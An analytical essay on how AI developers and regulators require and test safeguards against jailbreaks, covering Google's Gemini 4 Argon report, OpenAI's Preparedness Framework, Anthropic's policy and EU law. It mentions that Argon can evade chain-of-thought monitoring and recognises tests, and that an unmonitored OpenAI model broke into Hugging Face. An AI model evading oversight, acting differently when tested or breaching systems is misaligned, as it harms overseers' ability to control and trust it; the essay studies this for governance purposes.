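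Google DeepMind's framework now describes the attacker that a security red team should imitate, but it doesn't do this for the red team that attacks the model. G42's framework includes such a description in its four levels of safeguards.

Google's reasons for stopping at level 2+ differ by risk. For biological and similar weapons, it argues that the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be able to steal it. For cyber attack, it accepts that well-resourced states might want the weights, but thinks automated defences and the harm to innovation are reasons against stricter security. It can also use less than the recommended level if it judges its existing security adequate, or if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. If Google did publish them, a good result from a jailbreak test would provide very little assurance, since users could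 remove the safeguards.

### What Google found in Gemini 4 Argon

Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest frontier model, shows how the company uses this discretion. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced it on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon* as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October. It has 217 pages, while the model card, a summary that accompanies a release, has 14. Zvi Mowshowitz, who comments on AI as thezvi, reviewed both and welcomed the report's length.

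Google reported a marked rise in dangerous capabilities over earlier Gemini models. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it could not rule out "the unmitigated model approaching several significant capability thresholds", and it named three:

- the cyber CCL, for significant help with high-impact attacks;
- the CBRN CCL, in respect of biological information that could contribute to severe harm;
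- the stealth and situational awareness TCL, for an ability to undermine or evade human oversight.

Under the framework, a model that comes near a CCL triggers a response plan, while a model that reaches one needs a safety case before release. Google's phrase, with the word "approaching", could describe either situation. Mowshowitz reads it to mean that the model may have crossed the thresholds. Google says it added safeguards in response to the new capabilities, which is the cautious course in both cases.

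Neither harmful manipulation nor the automation of AI research is among the three. Google concluded that Argon had not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end, although some parts of the work were becoming automated with people still involved. These negative findings deserve a little more suspicion than the positive ones, because Mowshowitz reports that Argon recognises tests far more often than its predecessors. He finds evidence in both directions on how much this affected the results. If it led Google to underrate the model's cyber skills, the damage is limited because Google strengthened the cyber safeguards anyway, but an underrated ability to manipulate people would not have triggered the same process.

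### The safeguards and how Google tested them

Argon's safeguards work in layers. Google filters its training data and trains the model to refuse some requests. While the model is in use, classifiers check its inputs and outputs, probes read its internal signals, and simpler rules search for suspicious patterns. Other monitors follow the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian news report, describes three layers that work against jailbreaks. One looks at the request in the context of the whole conversation, another catches requests that only appear innocent, and a third can end the conversation if the reasoning turns towards something harmful. Google also acts against accounts afterwards.

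Monitoring a model's reasoning depends on the model writing down what it is actually doing. Google says it avoids training Argon directly against these monitors, since a model trained that way might learn to hide its reasoning and continue the behaviour. According to Mowshowitz, Argon can often evade this kind of monitoring if it has a motive to, but doing so worsens its performance on hard tasks. This weakness matters more for a model with its own aims than for an ordinary jailbreak, in which the user has something to hide.

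Google divides its tests of the misuse safeguards into two groups. It ran coverage evaluations for cyber attack and for CBRN, which, as the name suggests, check whether safeguards respond across the whole range of requests they should catch. Its adversarial tests cover people trying to get around the safeguards, and Google reports these separately for cyber attack and for chemical and biological harm. Safeguards with good coverage but poor robustness would stop careless users but not determined ones. Safeguards could also withstand every known trick on the subjects they cover but miss a neighbouring subject, where no trick is needed.

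Google evaluates the severity of a jailbreak as well as the model's robustness. A severity grade distinguishes a trick that yields a single answer from a universal jailbreak, while a simple count would treat them the same. The grade is only informative if readers know what each level means.

Punto Informatico reports that in Google's internal evaluations Argon refused dangerous requests, such as writing code to exploit a software flaw or making a biological weapon, and blocked more CBRN requests than earlier models. The increase is some evidence of better coverage, though a model can also block more requests by refusing more harmless chemistry questions. The results are weaker evidence about jailbreaks, since attackers will avoid phrasing requests in ways the model is known to refuse.

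The most precise figure in the Italian report, 0.7 per cent, is the share of cases in which Argon followed a prompt injection, an instruction that someone has hidden in a web page, a piece of code or an email. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. A model could be excellent at ignoring hidden instructions and still be jailbroken by its user, so the figure does not measure how well Argon resists jailbreaks.

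Google's report includes sections on independent external testing for all three misuse risks in its assessment of the model's capabilities. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) also reports Google's statement that internal and external red teams had tested the safeguards against cyber and CBRN misuse. This testing went beyond Google's framework, which requires neither red teams nor external testers.

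Google could not rule out the CCLs for cyber attack and biological information, so the argument for releasing Argon to the public depends heavily on evidence that its safeguards against misuse work. Google gives that evidence eight pages of the report, including roughly one page each for the jailbreak results on cyber attack and on chemical and biological harm. It gives about 34 pages to whether Argon has dangerous capabilities for misuse. Page counts are a crude measure of effort, and publishing some details of a safeguard would help attackers.

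### Complaints about the report

Mowshowitz found the report frustrating because it often gave scores with "no way to tell what they meant". He thought the presentation of the thresholds was sloppy and confusing. He also accused Google of some spin because it compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. His clearest example was sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users, and he said there were several more.

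He would also have liked more detail on the safeguards, which Google kept vague to protect trade secrets. This omission is the easiest to excuse, because an exact description of a classifier could help rivals and could help attackers even more. These concerns don't justify unclear scores, because Google could explain what a grade means, how long its red teams worked and how skilled they were without revealing how any attack or defence operates.

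Google wrote in the model card that its red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", which did not reassure Mowshowitz. The statement seems to concern Google's ordinary content policies, not the severe risks the framework covers. Still, it shows that Google can require a particular red-team result before a launch. The framework has no such requirement for models that might help with a biological attack.

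Google has moved towards its critics in other respects. The GovAI author had suggested in the spring that Google say more about the overall level of risk from its models. The Argon report adds overall assessments of the risk of losing control of the company's models and of how far AI has automated its research. Google says it expanded its reporting because capabilities are advancing quickly and the public deserves more transparency. Mowshowitz sees a general shift towards such overall judgements, and thinks they work if a company has a strong safety culture but fail completely if its leaders only want to appear safe. He considers the three major developers' release decisions reasonable so far, but complains that "no one is willing to commit to anything".

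### The two-week restricted release

Google first gave Argon to a group of cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program, which provides trusted access (release to vetted users only). Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* quotes Kavukcuoglu as saying that these defenders and Google's own teams would get a version "without cyber guardrails". A company that wants to repair its software needs a model that will look for flaws, which a model with strict safeguards may refuse to do.

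Meanwhile, Google kept adjusting the safeguards for everyone else. It said it would gather feedback from early testers "as we iterate on guardrails" and that it was taking part in the US government's voluntary scheme for access to models before release, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. Feedback from defenders helps show where safeguards block legitimate work. It is a weaker test of whether they stop attackers, partly because defenders have no reason to attack the safeguards and partly because testers whose version has no cyber guardrails can't try to bypass them.

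The restricted phase lasted thirteen days. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced in a second post that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could use the model. Access was open to customers on the paid tier of Google's API and subscribers to its Pro and Ultra plans, according to Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google widened access to Fairwind at the same time, so the restricted version remains available alongside the public one.

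The framework doesn't require a phased release or set a minimum length for one, but the practice fits its rules. The scope of a release is one of the five factors, and user verification is one of the six example safeguards. The jailbreak tests provide evidence about the safeguards that restrict public access to Argon's cyber abilities. The Fairwind version lacks those safeguards, so the tests provide no evidence about its safety, which depends on whom Google admits, how well those organisations protect their accounts, and whether Google notices if one of them misuses the model.

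## What OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers require

The public version of Argon needed evidence from jailbreak tests, while the version without cyber guardrails needed checks on its customers. OpenAI separates these kinds of evidence more clearly than Google does. Under its framework, OpenAI can argue that attackers won't be able to get dangerous help, that staff will catch them in time, or that nobody with access will try. The framework lists possible evidence for each argument.

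### OpenAI's safeguards report

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. Before the company releases a model rated High, its staff must identify the plausible ways the release could lead to severe harm and choose safeguards against each one. They must also choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and set an "efficacy threshold" for it to reach.

The results go into a Safeguards Report, which should match every route to its safeguards, detail how well those safeguards work, estimate the residual risk, and disclose any notable limitations in the evidence.

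On paper this is stricter than Google's procedure, which has not included a target for safeguards since version 2.0. But OpenAI's staff set the efficacy thresholds themselves, and the framework doesn't list them. It also doesn't require staff to set a threshold before they see how the safeguard performs.

In version 2, OpenAI also dropped its 2023 plan to rerun the capability tests with the safeguards switched on. It called that approach "flawed" in the change log and replaced it with an assessment of each safeguard. It also gave less priority to safety drills, in favour of continuous red teaming.

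A Safeguards Report can cover more than one model. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards and little new stress testing, because it can reuse what it has. Reuse is reasonable for a classifier that runs separately from the model, but less so for refusal training, which is part of the model and can change with each version. According to thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, that jailbreak resistance had got worse in both new models and that it had adjusted what they refuse. He notes that the adjustment only partly solved the problem.

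### Three claims about malicious users

OpenAI can show that its safeguards are sufficient by making at least one of three claims about every plausible known route to severe harm. The table lists the evidence OpenAI suggests for each claim.

| Claim | What it means | Evidence OpenAI lists |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Users can't get the dangerous help, for example because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks | Automated and expert red teaming, scored as success for the resources spent; how often jailbreaks appeared in earlier releases; results of jailbreak bounties and benchmarks |
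| Usage monitoring | Monitors stop or catch misusers before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale | Red teaming of each detection and review step; the past speed of the human monitoring teams; the time taken to patch a known jailbreak; how many accounts a red team can create unnoticed |
| Trust-based access | The people with access won't use the model for severe harm | Release to gradually wider groups, with careful monitoring for abuse |

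Scoring a red team by the resources it uses is a good idea. A jailbreak that an amateur finds in an hour is much more worrying than one that takes specialists three months, but simply counting jailbreaks gives both the same weight.

The usage monitoring claim assumes that some jailbreaks will work, so the red team has to test whether anyone notices them. OpenAI proposes to measure both recall, the share of harmful requests that the monitors catch, and precision, the share of their alarms that are correct. A monitor that flagged every request would have perfect recall but be useless, because nobody could review all the alarms. Response speed also matters. A team that responds within a day may be quick enough to stop an attacker who needs two weeks of advice, but much too slow to stop a cyber attack that takes an hour.

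Trust-based access has the least evidence behind it. OpenAI lists identity checks and measures to stop banned users from returning as possible safeguards, but the only assessment it suggests is a gradual release with monitoring, which can reveal misuse only after a user has had the chance to attempt it. The test in which a red team creates new accounts would also help assess these safeguards, although OpenAI lists it under monitoring.

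A strong claim can make up for a weak one. For example, OpenAI could give a few hospitals a model that is fairly easy to jailbreak and rely only on trusting them not to misuse it. Google's five factors also allow this, but a Safeguards Report makes it easier for a reviewer to see which claim the developer is relying on.

The tests are optional, as OpenAI describes its lists as illustrations and not as a definitive checklist. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said version 2 had "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficiently minimising a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, described the new version as clearly better than the old one but objected that the parts on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair, because OpenAI names useful things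 to measure, such as the time taken to patch a jailbreak, but doesn't commit to any particular time.

OpenAI's promise to work with third parties to stress-test safeguards also depends on whether it decides that a release warrants this and whether good testers are available. It says it may seek out testers particularly for models above the High threshold.

### The Safety Advisory Group

The Safety Advisory Group, which also reviews capability results, decides whether the Safeguards Report is convincing. It considers how capable the model is, what harm could follow, how well the safeguards work, and what comparable models from other companies already make possible. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or, if it finds the safeguards insufficient, propose stronger ones or a more limited release.

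The group only advises. OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and can do so without the group taking part. The company's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

OpenAI has stricter rules than Google for relaxing safeguards in response to a competitor. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first rigorously confirm this and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Google can take competitors' models into account without announcing it.

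### The 2026 rewrite

The April 2025 edition describes evidence for safeguards only at the High level. OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It had not done so when *Path to Astra*, its post of 1 September 2026, designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. The post sets out the safeguards required at that level and links to the 2025 framework for the threshold. OpenAI therefore published its requirements for a Critical model when it already had one, which a framework written in advance should prevent.

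OpenAI had announced a rewrite two weeks earlier, on 18 August. It said that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building, as Constantin reports. The new edition is to combine three kinds of protection across training and release: monitoring, alignment (training a model not to take harmful or unauthorised actions) and security. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the measures that OpenAI was already applying:

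- Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. They pass possible problems to automated investigators.
- OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing.
- If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false, they should pause the activity.
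- The rule covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20 per cent to the computation it monitors. It had not been monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

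The 2025 edition had already suggested tests of how well OpenAI could contain a model. These included "canary evaluations", in which staff check whether a model can get past a simpler version of the company's security controls. If it can, they are warned before the real controls are at risk. But these tests were also only illustrations, and OpenAI did not have to run them.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI would like this documentation to meet the standard of a safety case, as in aviation or nuclear power, but calls that an "aspirational north star". Google requires a safety case before it releases a model at a misuse CCL. OpenAI's proposal would apply much earlier, though it addresses risks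 from the model itself more than jailbreaks by users.

By 18 November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. Its account of the three stages explains how its reliance on each protection changes:

- In research, where staff know least about how a model will behave, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models act as the red team and keep trying to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from.
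- In internal deployment, employees can connect a model to the wider internet, Slack, code and company systems, according to the Chinese report IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI then relies more on alignment, controls on the whole system, and monitoring as events happen.
- In external deployment, the public or other organisations can use the model, and the user may be the attacker. The Safeguards Report was designed mainly for this stage.

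IT之家 reports that OpenAI also has a "control room" that can stop further output from a research task within 35 seconds of an order. This limit and the 30-minute limits are the closest OpenAI has come to publishing pass marks, but they cover how fast the company reacts to a misbehaving model, not how long its safeguards withstand a person trying to jailbreak it.

The role of the Safety Advisory Group has become less clear. In the 2025 edition it reviews every release the framework covers, whereas in the November post decisions about a model's protections "may be reviewed" with it. The looser wording might only reflect how many internal steps the new process covers, since many of them would not need a committee.

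No new edition of the framework seems to have appeared by late November 2026. The GPT-6.2 system card still uses the High and Critical thresholds, and it rates both models Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's rules are currently spread across the 2025 framework, several posts, and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for its legal duties. Only the *Frontier Governance Framework* requires OpenAI to record why it accepts a risk, including any foreseeable conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold. The discovery of a universal jailbreak would be an obvious example of such a condition, although OpenAI doesn't give any examples.

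### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic used to demand more of its red teams than either company did. Its policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and a model that reached a capability threshold needed the corresponding level's safeguards. Version 2.2, in force from 14 May 2025, required a model at ASL-3 to be robust to persistent attempts to misuse the dangerous capability.

To show this, Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had mapped the threats, and build several layers of defence. Its red teaming had to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to be able to consistently get information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. The company also had to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in risk, and specify in advance what evidence would show that the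 system was working as intended.

The red-teaming clause describes both an attacker and a result, but several of its terms are open to judgement. "Consistently" means that a single leaked answer would not count as a failure, which makes sense for a weapon that takes many correct answers to build. This wording directs the red team towards universal jailbreaks. "Realistic" resources are less clearly defined, but for ASL-3 Anthropic had in mind people with fairly modest means, so the standard didn't require safeguards that could defeat a government. Nobody had defined "highly unlikely" as a percentage.

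Anthropic first applied the standard on 22 May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It did so as a precaution because, unlike with every earlier model, it could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model had done so. The new safeguards covered a narrow range of weapons-related requests and focused on preventing universal jailbreaks.

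Anthropic later counted ASL-3 as one of the policy's successes. It said that the need to comply had pushed it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers for inputs and outputs, and that these had proved affordable. Anthropic is judging its own policy, but the claim is plausible because a launch date gives a team good reason to finish its classifier.

The uncertainty about the threshold has persisted. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't use those tests to argue that the risk is low, though passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had come out by the time the trial ended.

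### What version 3 kept

Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced the Safety Levels with a table of thresholds that has two columns of responses. One column contains Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever other companies do. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. (The same rewrite dropped its pledge to pause.) Version 3.4, from July 2026, keeps this structure. For testing, the main changes from version 2.2 are these:

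| Subject | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of defence | Required for ASL-3 | Company plan: maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, with classifiers at least as robust as the original ones |
| Carrying out red teaming | Required for ASL-3 | Company plan: red teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence to keep assessing the threat of jailbreaks |
| What the testing must show | Realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently | Industry recommendation: a strong case that jailbreaks can't reliably and sustainably get around the protections |
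| Reacting to jailbreaks | Quick enough to prevent a meaningful increase in risk | Industry recommendation: measures for quickly detecting misuse and acting on it, or restrictions on the model |
| Quality of the red team | No target | Roadmap goal: find potential jailbreaks better than all the participants in the bug bounties together |

Anthropic is still committed to testing, but the finding it used to require is now only a recommendation. It expects to meet that recommendation continuously for known weapons, though it says it can't make guarantees "about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". That is honest, and no developer could promise that nobody will ever find a jailbreak. But version 2.2 required only a convincing demonstration before release, which is possible even if attackers improve later.

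The new version is firmer in one respect, because it makes Anthropic's original classifiers a minimum standard. Anthropic calls these Constitutional Classifiers because it trained them from a written set of rules about permitted content. If a new model's classifiers were easier to defeat than the originals, Anthropic would be breaking its plan. OpenAI's framework has no such minimum, so the drop in jailbreak resistance that OpenAI found in GPT-6.2 did not by itself breach the framework.

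The gap between what Anthropic recommends for developers and what it plans to do itself grows with the danger. For novel biological and chemical weapons, it recommends that developers make jailbreaks unreliable even for well-resourced and well-staffed attackers. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of requests, and to propose ways for policymakers to detect such threats early. ASL-3 protections were designed to stop much weaker attackers, so Anthropic may not meet its own recommendation even if it carries out this plan.

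Anthropic also changed that threshold after a few months. In version 3.0, a model reached it if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support cause far more damage than COVID-19. In version 3.4, damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough, but the model must be able to stand in for scarce experts. It's hard to say whether the lower damage level or the stricter capability requirement matters more without knowing what Anthropic's tests found.

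The red-team goal comes from a second document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public targets against which it will grade itself, not hard commitments, and says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it has failed to reach it. This goal is a good one because it compares the company's testers with hundreds of outsiders who have a financial reason to succeed. The comparison could still mislead if the bounty attracted few good attackers, so Anthropic would need to publish some information about who took part.

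Some of the recommendations could become commitments again. An appendix to the policy contains promises that apply if Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are following the same rules.

Risk Reports are meant to compensate for the looser commitments by disclosing more information. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months, covering all of its publicly available models, and internal ones if they add significant risk. Each report must explain how the models' capabilities, the threats and the safeguards relate to one another, assess the overall risk, and give the reasoning on whether the benefits justify it. It must also address any gap between the company's protections and its recommendations to the industry, which could reveal the novel-weapons gap.

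In some circumstances, outside experts must review a version of the report with few or no redactions. Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require this, though it was running pilots. An outside reviewer who found the jailbreak evidence weak could say so publicly, which may be more useful than a strict standard that only the company checks.

### Five other developers

Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA have shorter frameworks and give less detail about attacking their own safeguards. The table describes the editions they published in 2025, and later editions may differ.

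| Developer | Does it require safeguard testing? | Against which attacker? | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Indirectly, by judging the risk that remains with safeguards in place | Those in its threat scenarios | A "moderate" risk rating before release; no figure |
| xAI | Yes, by measuring how often the model answers restricted queries | Not specified | An answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 |
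| Microsoft | Indirectly, by judging the risk that remains with safeguards in place | Not specified for safeguards | A "medium" risk rating or lower; no figure |
| Amazon | Yes, by evaluating the model again with safeguards applied | Not specified | Safeguards adequately reduce the risk; no figure |
| NVIDIA | No general duty, although red teaming is one of its measures | Not specified | None |

Amazon has the clearest requirement for a second test. After a model reaches a critical threshold and safeguards are added, the company evaluates it again and won't deploy it if the safeguards are inadequate. Meta and Microsoft require a certain rating before release, but their own staff assign it. Their frameworks would allow the release of a model rated "moderate" whether that rating was based on months of adversarial testing or just a meeting.

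G42 describes the attacker, but few of the other companies do. This is the most serious omission, and a company could correct it in a paragraph.

### What xAI's number adds and misses

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 contains the only figure in the table. Before deployment, a model must answer less than 1 out of 20 restricted queries, meaning requests for help with things like biological and chemical weapons. (xAI's other numerical limit, a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on a test called MASK, concerns lying and has nothing to do with jailbreaks.)

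xAI's numerical limit is useful because xAI can fail to meet it. If a model answered 60 out of 1,000 restricted queries, or 6 per cent, xAI could not release it without breaking its own rule. Under Google's framework, no test result could block a release in this way. A numerical limit also lets outsiders argue about whether it is strict enough.

xAI's limit on how often a model may answer restricted queries isn't very strict. If a model answers a restricted query 5 per cent of the time, just above what xAI permits, and an attacker keeps asking with the same chance at each attempt, the chance of at least one answer in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This passes 50 per cent at the fourteenth attempt and reaches about 64 per cent at the twentieth.

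That matters less if the attacker needs many answers and someone is monitoring the requests. At a 5 per cent success rate, each answer takes 20 attempts on average, so a project that needed 30 answers would take about 600 forbidden requests, and a competent monitoring team should notice them long before the end. The same rate could therefore be tolerable or dangerous depending on how good the monitoring is, which is a reason to prefer OpenAI's separate claims to a single figure.

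An average also doesn't show where the failures are. A model that answers 40 queries out of 1,000 has a rate of 4 per cent however those answers are distributed. If they are scattered over every subject, they probably wouldn't help anyone build anything. But if a single approach works on all 40 of the test's questions about one class of pathogen, the model is vulnerable to a universal jailbreak for that subject and still gets the same passing score.

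Finally, the limit doesn't depend on how hard the testers tried. xAI could make it much more informative by stating a limit for each subject and saying how skilled the testers were and how long they had.

### Requiring a process and requiring a result

A town can require every school to hold a fire drill each term, or it can require that everyone can get out of the building within three minutes. A school that takes eleven minutes complies with the first rule as long as it holds the drill, but it violates the second and has to widen a door or move a class downstairs. A head teacher could also meet the three-minute limit by timing the drill on a Saturday with six staff in the building.

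Most of the developers' rules about safeguards are of the first kind. At a CCL, Google must test for robustness and write a safety case, and OpenAI must write a Safeguards Report. Each must then decide that the remaining risk is acceptable, but no stated test result requires it to decide otherwise. xAI's limit is of the second kind and is open to the Saturday problem, because the framework doesn't specify how difficult the queries must be.

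A good argument for process rules is that attackers change their methods. A required test result that was hard to achieve in 2025 may mean little two years later, but a duty to keep red teaming adapts to new attacks without anyone rewriting the framework. Such a duty also gives staff less reason to aim for a score, which is a danger when a launch depends on that score.

Anthropic's old clause required red teaming and also stated what the red team had to show, assuming attackers with realistic resources. The wording was too vague to settle close cases, but it would have been very difficult to claim that the model met the standard if testers with modest resources had found a universal jailbreak that gave real help with weapons and Anthropic could not fix it.

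Anthropic's new minimum also specifies a result, that classifiers be at least as robust as the originals, which is useful if Anthropic measures robustness properly. Developers patch the attacks they know about, so a new classifier will nearly always do better than the old one against old attacks. To find out whether it is as robust, testers have to attack both classifiers with methods that haven't been used on either before.

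## What the law and outside testers add

EU law now requires adversarial testing of the most capable AI models. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means risks specific to the most advanced models that could spread widely and do serious damage, for instance to public health or security. Developers must evaluate these models using state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. These duties began on 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market.

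Article 55 doesn't set a capability threshold or a pass mark, or specify which kind of adversarial testing it requires. On a narrow reading, a developer could comply by red-teaming a model with its safeguards removed and never attacking the safeguards. A second document supplies most of the missing detail.

### What the Code of Practice asks

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A developer that doesn't sign must still satisfy Article 55 and show the Commission another adequate means of doing so.

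Signatories to the Code must adopt a safety framework and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They may release a model only after determining that its systemic risks are acceptable. They choose the criteria themselves, but they must leave a safety margin for weak elicitation, later gains in capability, and attackers getting around the safeguards. Google's framework lists the last two only as factors that its assessors "could" consider.

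The Code is also more explicit than Article 55 about jailbreaks. It requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks (retraining a model to remove its refusals) as examples. Developers must test safeguards under this pressure, and the more a release depends on them, the broader and deeper the tests must be. This is sensible, because a model that contains no useful information about weapons needs little safeguard testing.

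Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report. It has to include:

- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers have fully drawn out the model's capabilities;
- all the evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, with an account of how the testers got them;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
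- the reasons for judging the risk acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

The last item probably explains why OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a similar requirement. The random samples let a regulator check whether answers the developer scored as harmless really were. But the AI Office has to keep what it receives confidential, so the public may never see the evidence. The Code also sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently robust", so it leaves developers nearly as much room for judgement as their own frameworks do.

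### Outside evaluators under the Code

Besides having their own staff assess a new model, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators do so. The evaluators should get suitable access, which may include the model's internal signals, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission. This protects both the evaluators and the test, because a developer that could study the attacks might patch only those and leave the underlying weakness.

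One of two exceptions lets a developer skip outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The new model must score no higher on relevant capability benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't add materially to the risk, and have no known differences, including in its safeguards, that would foreseeably add to the risk. The word "known" is a weak point because jailbreak resistance can get worse between versions, and a developer may not find out unless someone attacks the new one.

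The other exception applies when a developer looks early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none. It may then go ahead without them, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This is reasonable as long as good testers are scarce, though it gives a developer in a hurry little reason to search harder than required.

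The evaluators' work falls under an appendix that covers tests of both capabilities and safeguards. The appendix doesn't expressly require outsiders to do both, so a developer might hire them to test a model's capabilities and leave attacks on its safeguards to its own staff.

### The Commission's powers

For the first year, the AI Office could not enforce any of this. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported that its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can first demand documents. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent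 experts supports the AI Office.

If such an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer for further safeguards. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer first. A developer that ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

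The Commission used the first of these powers within weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests for information, one of which covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. It dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler may be the more reliable source because he is a lawyer whose firm represents developers. He adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

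It is less clear how many companies had to answer questions about safety. Arab 48 reported in October that the European Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures. Mondaq gives the same number for the other set of requests, about copyright and training data. Mondaq's version seems more likely, since the Commission says that only a small number of developers fall under the safety rules. The Commission has not named the recipients, and a request does not imply that a company has broken the law.

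When a journalist asked on 11 September about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. So far, though, the Commission appears to have used its powers only to ask questions.

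### Publishing a framework and being audited on it

American state laws build on the developers' own frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes broadly the same approach. Illinois's SB 315 also requires an outside audit of whether the developer has followed its framework.

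Suppose a framework promises two weeks of red teaming before every release, and the company stops after three days. This breaks a law that requires companies to publish and follow their frameworks, but someone has to find out, and the people who know mostly work for the company. An auditor would ask for the testers' records and see that eleven days were missing. If the framework promises only "appropriate testing", the company can stop after three days under either kind of law, and the auditor would probably have to report that it had complied.

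An audit is therefore only about as useful as the promises it checks. Under Google's framework, an auditor could check that a safety case exists, but would have no standard for judging the red team behind it. An audit also differs from a red-team test. An auditor can confirm that a company spent two weeks attacking its own safeguards, but that doesn't show whether a better attacker would have got through.

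Laws that require a company to follow whatever it publishes make each firm promise a legal risk, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer "may" to "will". Companies can avoid some of that risk by writing a separate document for the regulator. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a GovAI author, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this. It tentatively welcomes Google's decision not to do the same.

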